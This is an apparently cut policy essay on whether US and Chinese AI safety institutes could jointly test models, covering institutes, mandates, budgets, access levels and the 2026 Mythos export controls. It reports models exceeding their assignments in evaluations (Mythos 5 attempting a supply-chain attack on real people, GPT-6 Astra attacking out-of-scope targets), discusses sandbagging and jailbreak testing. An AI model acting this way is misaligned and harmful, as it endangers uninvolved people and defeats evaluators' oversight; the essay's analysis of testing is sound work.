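# Whether joint AI testing among allied safety institutes can extend to rival states

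## The institutes, their joint tests and the question of rivals

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI models and develops better ways to test them. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when given tools, carry out tasks on a computer. In 2024 and 2025, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and several other countries tested some of these models together, but China did not take part. It is an open question whether rival governments, especially those of the United States and China, can also test models together.

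The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The British institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025 and goes by UK AISI under both names.

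CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The same report described a centre with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. The draft is about method and does not replace the missing reports on how particular models performed, which Congress had begun asking about in August.

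### What testing a model involves

The simplest kind of test is a set of prompts. Testers put each one to the model, mark the answers and report the percentage correct. GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths word problems, works this way. So does DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the US company Scale AI announced in October 2026 under a partnership with CAISSI. The questions cover knowledge that could serve good or bad purposes, and the best models answered roughly 67% correctly, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Often another model marks the answers and a person who knows the right ones checks the marking. When a prompt requests something harmful, the testers have no ordinary answer key and must first agree on what counts as an acceptable reply.

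An agent task is closer to real work. The model gets a virtual computer environment, some software tools and a goal, such as solving a hacking challenge or making another AI model run faster. It then works step by step until it reaches the goal or uses up its allowed steps.

Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse harmful requests. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. In the autumn of 2024, the US and UK institutes both tried jailbreaks on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US developer Anthropic. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the American testers got past the safeguards in most cases and the British testers did so "routinely".

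A test score needs a margin of error. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 94.8% ± 0.6 when UK AISI ran GSM8K on it, a range of 94.2% to 95.4%. Chance has more effect on small tests. In the US institute's cybersecurity test of 40 challenges, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), while the best of the comparison models solved 14 (35%). NIST warned that the smaller differences in its results might lie within the margin of error, and a gap of one challenge is surely one of those differences.

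### The Network and its exercises

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United States was its first chair. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

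The founders had practical reasons for working together. The fact sheet for the launch, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State*, listed harmonising approaches, avoiding duplicated resources and preventing a patchwork of rules that could hold back innovation. Duplication is expensive for an institute with $10 million a year. Working together also helps institutes test models in more languages. After the US institute had tested a model in fourteen languages, the members concluded that native speakers could have made the test more balanced, and few institutes have speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili on their own staff. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also argues that institutes which agree on how to measure can compare their findings.

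The joint tests of 2024 and 2025 were of two kinds. In one kind, the US and UK institutes tested a commercial model before its public release and gave the developer their findings. They did this twice, first with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then with OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the second test. Each institute ran its own tests, an arrangement known as parallel testing, which may be why MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

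The other kind of joint test involved the Network as a group and mostly used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The first exercise was a pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a summary of the second, on languages, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues later gave a full account of its main part in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Seah, Zheng and colleagues reported on the third, on agents, in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

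| Exercise | Participants | Model tested | Open or closed | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment test, November 2024 | US, UK | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Closed | Measure abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software; test safeguards; inform the developer | NIST |
| Pre-deployment test, December 2024 | US, UK | o1 (OpenAI) | Closed | Measure abilities in the same three fields; inform the developer | NIST |
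| Network pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | Try out joint testing and find where methods differ | Singapore AISI |
| Second Network exercise, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK in the lead; Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; US input on the cybersecurity part | Mistral Large (Mistral), Gemma 2 27B (Google) | Open | Develop a common method for tests in many languages | International Network of AI Safety Institutes; Vij and colleagues |
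| Third Network exercise, July 2025 | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea | Anonymous models, different ones in each of two strands | One open and one closed for fraud and data leaks; two open for cybersecurity | Improve methods for testing agents | Seah and colleagues |

The United States helped lead the pilot but is missing from the later lists of participants. Vij and colleagues do not name it in their report on the language part of the second exercise, and neither does Australia's Department of Industry in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). For the third exercise, it is absent from Seah and colleagues' list and from the one in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). No reason is given in the lists. However, for the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, the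 International Network of AI Safety Institutes credited the United States at the time with "input and analysis". The country also stayed in the group, and in July 2026 UK AISI still named it among the ten members.

### Testing to learn and testing to verify

All five exercises served people who wanted to learn from the results. Anthropic and OpenAI could use the findings before they released their models, and the institutes learned where their methods diverged. No decisions depended on the scores in the Network exercises, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes told readers not to take the February 2025 results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. For the pilot, Singapore AISI and its partners chose two benchmarks that they thought were probably saturated, meaning that good models already score near the top and the test hardly separates them. This did no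 harm because the aim was to practise the procedure, but a saturated benchmark would be nearly useless for checking a claim about a new model.

Testing to verify starts from a claim by a party that has a reason to slant it. Suppose the United States and China had both paused training of their most advanced models and agreed that either could resume once its model met an alignment condition. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend, and the condition might be a ceiling on how often the model, working as an agent, acts against its instructions. The side that wants to resume gains from a pass, while its rival gains from a failure or just a delay, so the rival's testers also have a motive to slant the result. Whatever the two institutes report, they have to convince officials who would rather not believe it.

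The o1 results illustrate the difficulty. On the US institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. On the UK institute's tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. These results don't contradict each other, because the institutes used different tasks and the gaps may be partly due to chance. Allies can discuss such a difference at their next technical meeting. But if the testers had been American and Chinese, and permission to resume training had depended on the outcome, each government would have had a credible result to support the conclusion it preferred.

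A verifier also has to be more suspicious of a low score. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. This work of drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. NIST added that a version better suited to tool use might do better still. The faults were presumably unintentional, but a developer that wanted its model to look weaker than it was could sandbag by leaving such faults in place or by training the model to underperform on tests. An institute that trusts the developer has little reason to look for sandbagging.

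If the pass mark were 95%, UK AISI's result of 94.8% ± 0.6 could be either a pass or a fail, and the two sides would need to have agreed beforehand who gets the benefit of the doubt.

Testing to learn and testing to verify overlap in method, and a verification regime would need agreed methods. The Network's members write in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators often work "to gather evidence to assess claims" about what AI can do, and they agree that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its report. An inspector would ask for the same thing. Rivals could also begin by testing to learn, since running a maths benchmark on a downloadable model requires almost no trust. But the allied exercises are much weaker evidence about good faith than about method, because the participants assumed good faith from the start.

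A government can of course test a rival's model without asking. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes evaluating "adversary" systems and looking for backdoors in them, and the centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. What the centre cannot do in this way is examine a model that its developer keeps closed, or produce a finding that Beijing has agreed in advance to accept. Those are the cases in which a joint test would add something, and they depend on five conditions:

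- Each side needs a counterpart with the authority to test and to answer for the result. Within the Network, every member brings an institute or a mandated office. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions that dates from February 2025.
- The testers need access to the model. Either the developer grants it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for a limited period, or the weights are public.
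- Both governments need tests and results that they can afford to show each other. Models can learn the answers to a test that circulates widely, which is why Scale AI wanted its chemistry questions to be ones that no model had seen, as FedScoop reported. A good test of hacking or weapons knowledge is sensitive in itself.
- They need shared records, meaning settings, code and transcripts in enough detail that someone can trace why two results differ.
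- They need grounds for believing that the model under test is the real one. NIST confined its findings to the version of o1 that the institutes had received and made no claim about any other. An inspector could not leave it there, because a pass for one version is worth little if the developer goes on to train or run another.

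## Finding a counterpart that is allowed to test

The American and British institutes could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet together only because their governments chose to cooperate and Anthropic chose to let the institutes test its model.

### What the allies signed

On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and share information about all their activities as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. Contracts can limit this sharing because a developer that lends out an unreleased model can insist on secrecy.

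In the British summary, the institutes only "intend" to carry out each activity. They intend only to "explore" staff exchanges, although the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, announced "expert personnel exchanges". If either government had done nothing, the other would probably have had no legal complaint.

The Network's pilot on Llama 3.1 was the kind of exercise anticipated in the memorandum. To test models before release, the institutes also needed the developers' cooperation. In August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for receiving major new models before and after release and for joint research on risks. NIST also planned to give the companies feedback together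 with the British institute, so the companies knew from the start that a foreign government office would be involved. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute could ask for a model but could not force a company to hand one over or act on the findings.

NIST tied the agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI and to voluntary commitments that developers had made to his administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the cooperation continued. By mid-2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI also had testing arrangements with the centre, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which offices in Washington and Beijing could join talks on AI safety.

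Legal power does not explain why allied testing worked, since UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Each government had one office whose staff knew how to test a model and had permission to discuss the results with the other office. The developers were willing to let both offices test their models, presumably because the testers were skilled and were looking for faults the companies wanted to fix anyway.

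An American developer has far less reason to show an unreleased model to Chinese testers than to testers from an allied country, and the same goes for a Chinese developer and American testers. Their governments would have to approve such a test and perhaps order it. Counterpart institutes in rival states therefore need political backing that the allied institutes could largely do without.

### The American centre and its limits

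The US centre's present mandate dates from its conversion in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists tasks that CAISI has kept almost word for word. The centre is the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. It makes voluntary agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also develops methods and runs evaluations with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and others.

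Working with security agencies did not prevent the allies from cooperating. UK AISI also works with such agencies, as the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But CAISI also has to assess foreign systems for "malign foreign influence", report on the state of international competition and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, so Chinese officials could reasonably regard it as a competitor. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion of testing because no other part of the US government has as much expertise. It also considers CAISI politically awkward as a formal counterpart because CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models.

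The centre cannot license a model or block its release. In 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In April the White House had removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, succeeded him.

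Other offices have since taken on more of the authority. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. National security agencies lead this work in coordination with the centre, using a classified benchmark for hacking ability. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force may have the political access that CAISSI lacks, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to turn its recommendations into binding rules.

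The Department of Energy holds another part of the expertise. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, has been testing since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society reports that this work takes place in a Top Secret environment. Any test on nuclear misuse would be hard to run without the NNSA's expertise, but the secrecy of its work makes it hard for the agency to test alongside Chinese colleagues.

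### What the institutes can afford

In their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin discuss what a US-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents would need. They put CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million and UK AISI's at nearly $90 million.

The American figure of $15 million combines regular and temporary money. Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was a ceiling, since the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ provides "up to $10,000,000". Transformer traces the other $5 million to a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The General Services Administration announced the award in July 2024, when the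 centre was called the US AI Safety Institute (GSA 2024). With the loan included, the centre has about a sixth of its British counterpart's money. ABC News reported one-eighth, which leaves out the loan.

The British figure soon went out of date. In its October budget the UK government gave UK AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) report. Neither gives the number of years the money covers, so nobody can add it to the annual budget, but the gap will surely widen.

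Congress may narrow it a little. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would put the centre into law. The bill would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre really needed closer to $100 million.

A legal footing might matter more for a test with China than the extra $10 million. An administration that can convert the centre by announcement could presumably close it the same way. A Chinese institute that agreed on a test procedure with CAISSI would want to know that the centre would still exist to answer for the results.

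### The Chinese side

China presents CnAISDA as its counterpart to the safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, along with advising the government, and that it did not appear to be designed to test advanced models independently. Because it is a network, the government does not have to choose one member institution over the others. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The leaders have said credibly that the government supports the association, but Singer and colleagues could not establish the exact relationship.

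The division of labour had changed little by about July 2026, when Asia Society wrote that the network does not test models but several of its members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest candidate. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another member, has practical experience in testing and standards. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a harder choice for Washington, which in 2025 put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations under US export restrictions. Asia Society also mentions the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi has led since its founding in February 2025.

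These institutions can test but have no power over the companies. That power belongs mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and algorithms. Before offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, a company may have to file it with the CAC and pass a security assessment. Under interim rules from 2023, regulators can also inspect the training data, the labels people attached to it and the algorithms, as Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express in September 2026.

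These powers do not amount to the kind of testing that CAISSI does. The news site Domino Theory describes the checks before release as "content security tests". A chatbot could pass one by avoiding forbidden subjects and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also apply only to public services. A company that only publishes a model's weights may not legally be providing one, Zhao says, so some of the most capable Chinese models could fall partly outside the system.

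Chinese authorities did pay more attention to such dangers in 2026, when the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already covered loss of control and the use of AI to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and it introduced a system for grading risks. The new version lists dangers that an alignment test would be meant to detect, such as models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao stresses that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to follow a model through training. TC260's guide to deploying AI agents safely, published in July, is not mandatory either.

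Lee and Hedlin describe stricter oversight by the CAC, which they say has recently required controls on how models behave, security tests and protection against loss of control. They do not name the rule. They also report that the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, have sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. If Beijing did restrict releases, somebody would need tests to decide which models were too dangerous.

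One possible procedure is an emerging framework from Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI. It sorts models by whether their weights are safe to publish. Developers could publish "green zone" models in full, release "yellow zone" models in stages or keep them on their own servers while testing continues, and hold back "red zone" models until a review. Lee and Hedlin recommend the framework as a template, but it leaves open who would do the reviewing.

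### Is there really no Chinese counterpart?

Lee and Hedlin say that China has no equivalent of CAISSI, by which they mean a specialised, central body with a specific mandate for AI safety, and on that definition they are right. Authority over AI is spread across the CAC, the industry ministry, the NDRC, the science ministry and others, while much of the technical expertise is in research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. An American official who wanted to arrange a joint test would not know whom to call, and the diplomats at the foreign ministry cannot direct any of the other agencies.

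Asia Society reaches a similar conclusion and calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee works at the Asia Society centre that published the analysis. But Singer and colleagues found the same weakness in CnAISDA a year earlier.

Asia Society, however, finds the gap in both countries. CAISI has the expertise but not the authority, and no American agency clearly decides when a model's abilities should trigger a government review before release. If a counterpart must be able to obtain a model and have its findings acted on, the United States has none to offer either. China is arguably ahead here, because its regulators can require a company to submit to an inspection before a public launch, while CAISI has to ask. In a joint test, a Chinese agency could use this power to make a reluctant developer take part, but its American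 partner could not promise the same.

That advantage is still partly theoretical. The power to compel a developer is useful only if someone competent examines what the developer hands over. Regulators' inspections now mostly cover content and data, and Lee and Hedlin doubt that some government bodies have enough technical capacity to do more. There is also no public sign that the CAC has ever used its powers to let foreign testers see a model.

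So the claim correctly describes how China's institutions are organised now, but it is misleading about what China could do. China has institutes that can test and regulators that can secure access, but no office that does both on the government's behalf. Beijing could create one by designating an existing institute, which should be quicker than building a new laboratory. Asia Society expects that the new dialogue between the two governments might push China to concentrate testing in fewer CnAISDA members and give them more authority.

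### Which pairings could work

Some combinations are much more plausible than others, and the best choice depends on the purpose of the test.

| American side | Chinese side | What they could do | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | CnAISDA | Agree on terms, contacts and methods | Testers on the Chinese side; power over developers on both |
| CAISSI | Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT | Test open-weight models and compare methods | A way to obtain closed models; a clear right to speak for their governments |
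| CAISSI | CAC with a technical institute | Examine a Chinese model that the CAC has required its developer to submit | An equivalent American power; CAC experience with tests of dangerous abilities |
| NNSA | A Chinese nuclear laboratory | Agree on which kinds of nuclear misuse to test for | An identified Chinese partner; results that either side could show |
| National Security Agency | Ministry of State Security | Discuss threats from AI-assisted hacking | Methods that either agency could reveal to the other |

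If the purpose of joint testing is to learn, CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory look like the best match. Both have people who evaluate models, and they could begin with open-weight ones. But they would start with almost no working relationship. Asia Society found that American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even when both attended the same international meetings. Even the British and American institutes planned joint work for months before they tested anything together.

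CnAISDA might be useful for introductions. Its members know one another and already deal with foreign institutes, and a Chinese laboratory would take less political risk by meeting Americans under the association's name. But if the Americans signed an agreement with CnAISDA alone, their partner would still have to find testers.

Pairing intelligence agencies has the opposite problem. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking and will insist on a role in evaluating American models, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence service belongs in the early stages of talks with China. Nuclear misuse may be an easier subject, because neither government wants more countries or groups to acquire nuclear weapons, but so far the Americans have tested models for it only in secret.

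If testing were used for verification, for example to decide whether training could resume, no single office on either side would be enough. In China, the CAC could order a developer to open its model, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the tests, with a written mandate from the central government to report the findings. This would fit the division of labour that Lee and Hedlin propose for China's part in the incident channel, in which the CAC sets expectations and technical bodies develop and validate the evaluations. Lee and Hedlin would leave rules on technology transfer and exports to the commerce ministry, so the ministry might also have to approve what foreign testers could see.

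On the American side, CAISSI could do the testing while the Super Intelligence Force spoke for the president. But under the current voluntary arrangements, they could not order Anthropic or OpenAI to open a model for testing. Congress could change that. One discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license independent auditors and require leading developers to hire one. It would not make companies follow the auditors' recommendations, however, and according to Transformer it has almost no chance in the current Congress. Until a law passes, any guarantee the United States offers China would depend on private companies choosing to cooperate.

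## Getting access to the model

Two competent offices with permission to test still need a model, and what they can learn depends on how much access the developer gives them. The table ranks six levels of access by how much the developer has to give up. Published weights come first because the developer has already released them.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What the developer exposes |
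|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Almost anything about the model itself, including how it behaves after further training | Nothing new, since anyone can download the model |
| Public interface | How the finished product treats an ordinary customer | Answers that any customer could buy |
| Access before release | Dangerous abilities, while there is still time to fix or delay the model | The abilities of a product that competitors have not seen |
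| Safeguards switched off | The most the model can do for someone who gets past its filters | A working tool for hacking or other misuse |
| Internal reasoning or closed weights | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it is hiding abilities | Good material for a copy or, with the weights, the model itself |
| An evaluator inside the laboratory | Which models exist and how the company trains and uses them | Trade secrets, security arrangements and unfinished research |

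How deeply testers can examine a model depends partly on whether its weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and read all the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. With a closed model, a tester needs the developer's help to do these things.

Most people use a closed model through its public interface, sending prompts over the internet while the model stays on the developer's computers. Testers can look for jailbreaks this way, but they can't reliably find out the worst the model could do. Developers add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers, so a low score on a hacking test may only mean that the classifiers blocked the test's prompts or the model's answers. To learn what a criminal could do after getting past the classifiers, testers need the developer to switch them off.

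Access to a model's reasoning helps testers work out why it did something. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, but developers often show customers only part of it. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that the victims rely on. The intended victims were real people with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulations and studied what the model wrote. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Testers who saw only the model's actions would have had little idea why it attacked.

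### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted in 2024

The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and had access to each model for only a limited period. They helped each other with methods and interpretation, and shared their initial findings with the developer before the model's release. The version of o1 that OpenAI gave them access to lacked some of the safeguards the company planned for the public version, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

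The testers needed part of that period to get the model working properly. They first tried it on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might limit its performance. Then they adjusted the prompts and the test environments and ran the full set. With o1 some faults remained, so they went back to the development set, made more repairs and ran everything again. US AISI and UK AISI describe a single full run for Claude, after which they corrected a few faulty tasks.

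The institutes acknowledge that the short testing window affected their results. Users have much longer to learn how to get the best out of a model, so they would probably find techniques the testers missed and, in Claude's case, better ways past its safeguards. The institutes also spent far less than it would have cost to have people do the tasks, and more time or more attempts might have raised the scores. The error bars on the o1 results do not account for how much the scores might change with a different agent design. The institutes wanted longer tests, more resources, a wider range of agent designs and monitoring after release so that they could draw clearer conclusions.

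The published accounts also give different figures for o1 on the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. The technical report gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model, whereas NIST's shorter account had given 36%.

Allies could accept these limits because no decision depended on the scores. Between rivals, a short window would help a developer that wanted a low score, since the testers might run out of time before repairing the faults. The two governments would need to agree on a minimum testing period and on whether time spent on repairs counts toward it. They would also need to change who hears the findings first. A developer that learns of a bad result before the other government does has time to contest it or patch the model, so both governments should probably receive the findings at the same time.

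### How far British access went in 2026

By 2026, British testers were working with much more dangerous models. In April, UK AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

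The institute then tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Fable, which Anthropic meant for general use, is a version of Mythos with stronger guardrails. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that only a handful of organisations had had such early access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists UK AISI among the groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

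The institute had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September and could test it with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (TNW, 2026) reports that in a full simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. Testers could hardly have measured this through a public product that refuses advanced hacking requests.

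A foreign government's institute has tested an unreleased American model that was highly capable at hacking and lacked its usual filters. This is the most encouraging precedent for testing between rivals. But the arrangement depended on the developer's goodwill and the US government's tolerance, and in June 2026 the government showed how suddenly it could cut off foreign users.

### The suspension of June 2026

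On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign from American users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable. The company said that officials had given only verbal evidence of it, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. A source told Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, that a similar measure, a ban on foreign nationals working on such models, had been floated in early discussions of the June executive order on AI but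 never reached a draft.

The Commerce Department imposed the ban by notifying one company by letter that it needed an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is the department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

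The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that providing cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the directive in court.

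The ban lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic had promised to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

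As Anthropic described it, the directive's ban covered staff at allied institutes just as it did other foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts non-US safety institutes among those that lose out when Washington restricts foreign access. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

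It is less clear whether UK AISI lost access. The minister told the Lords that the institute had tested both models and that both were now unavailable worldwide, but she did not say whether the institute's own access had stopped. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute was still allowed to test Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could otherwise use it. The institute was certainly running the model in July, so any interruption was probably short.

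Even so, the episode worried other institutes. At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates asked for access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar steps. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, described their concerns to Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

British access then became less certain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. It was apparently the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

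Reports emerged later that month that the institute would not get to test new models from Anthropic or OpenAI. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

It is too early to call this a settled policy, since OpenAI had let the institute test Astra only weeks before. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects more cases like it. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and TNW adds that a British-led network of institutes could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. If Britain needs such a guarantee, China would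 almost certainly need one too.

### What blocks the same access for China

Chinese testers would start without access to even the public interface. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese institute would probably break either company's terms just by opening an ordinary account.

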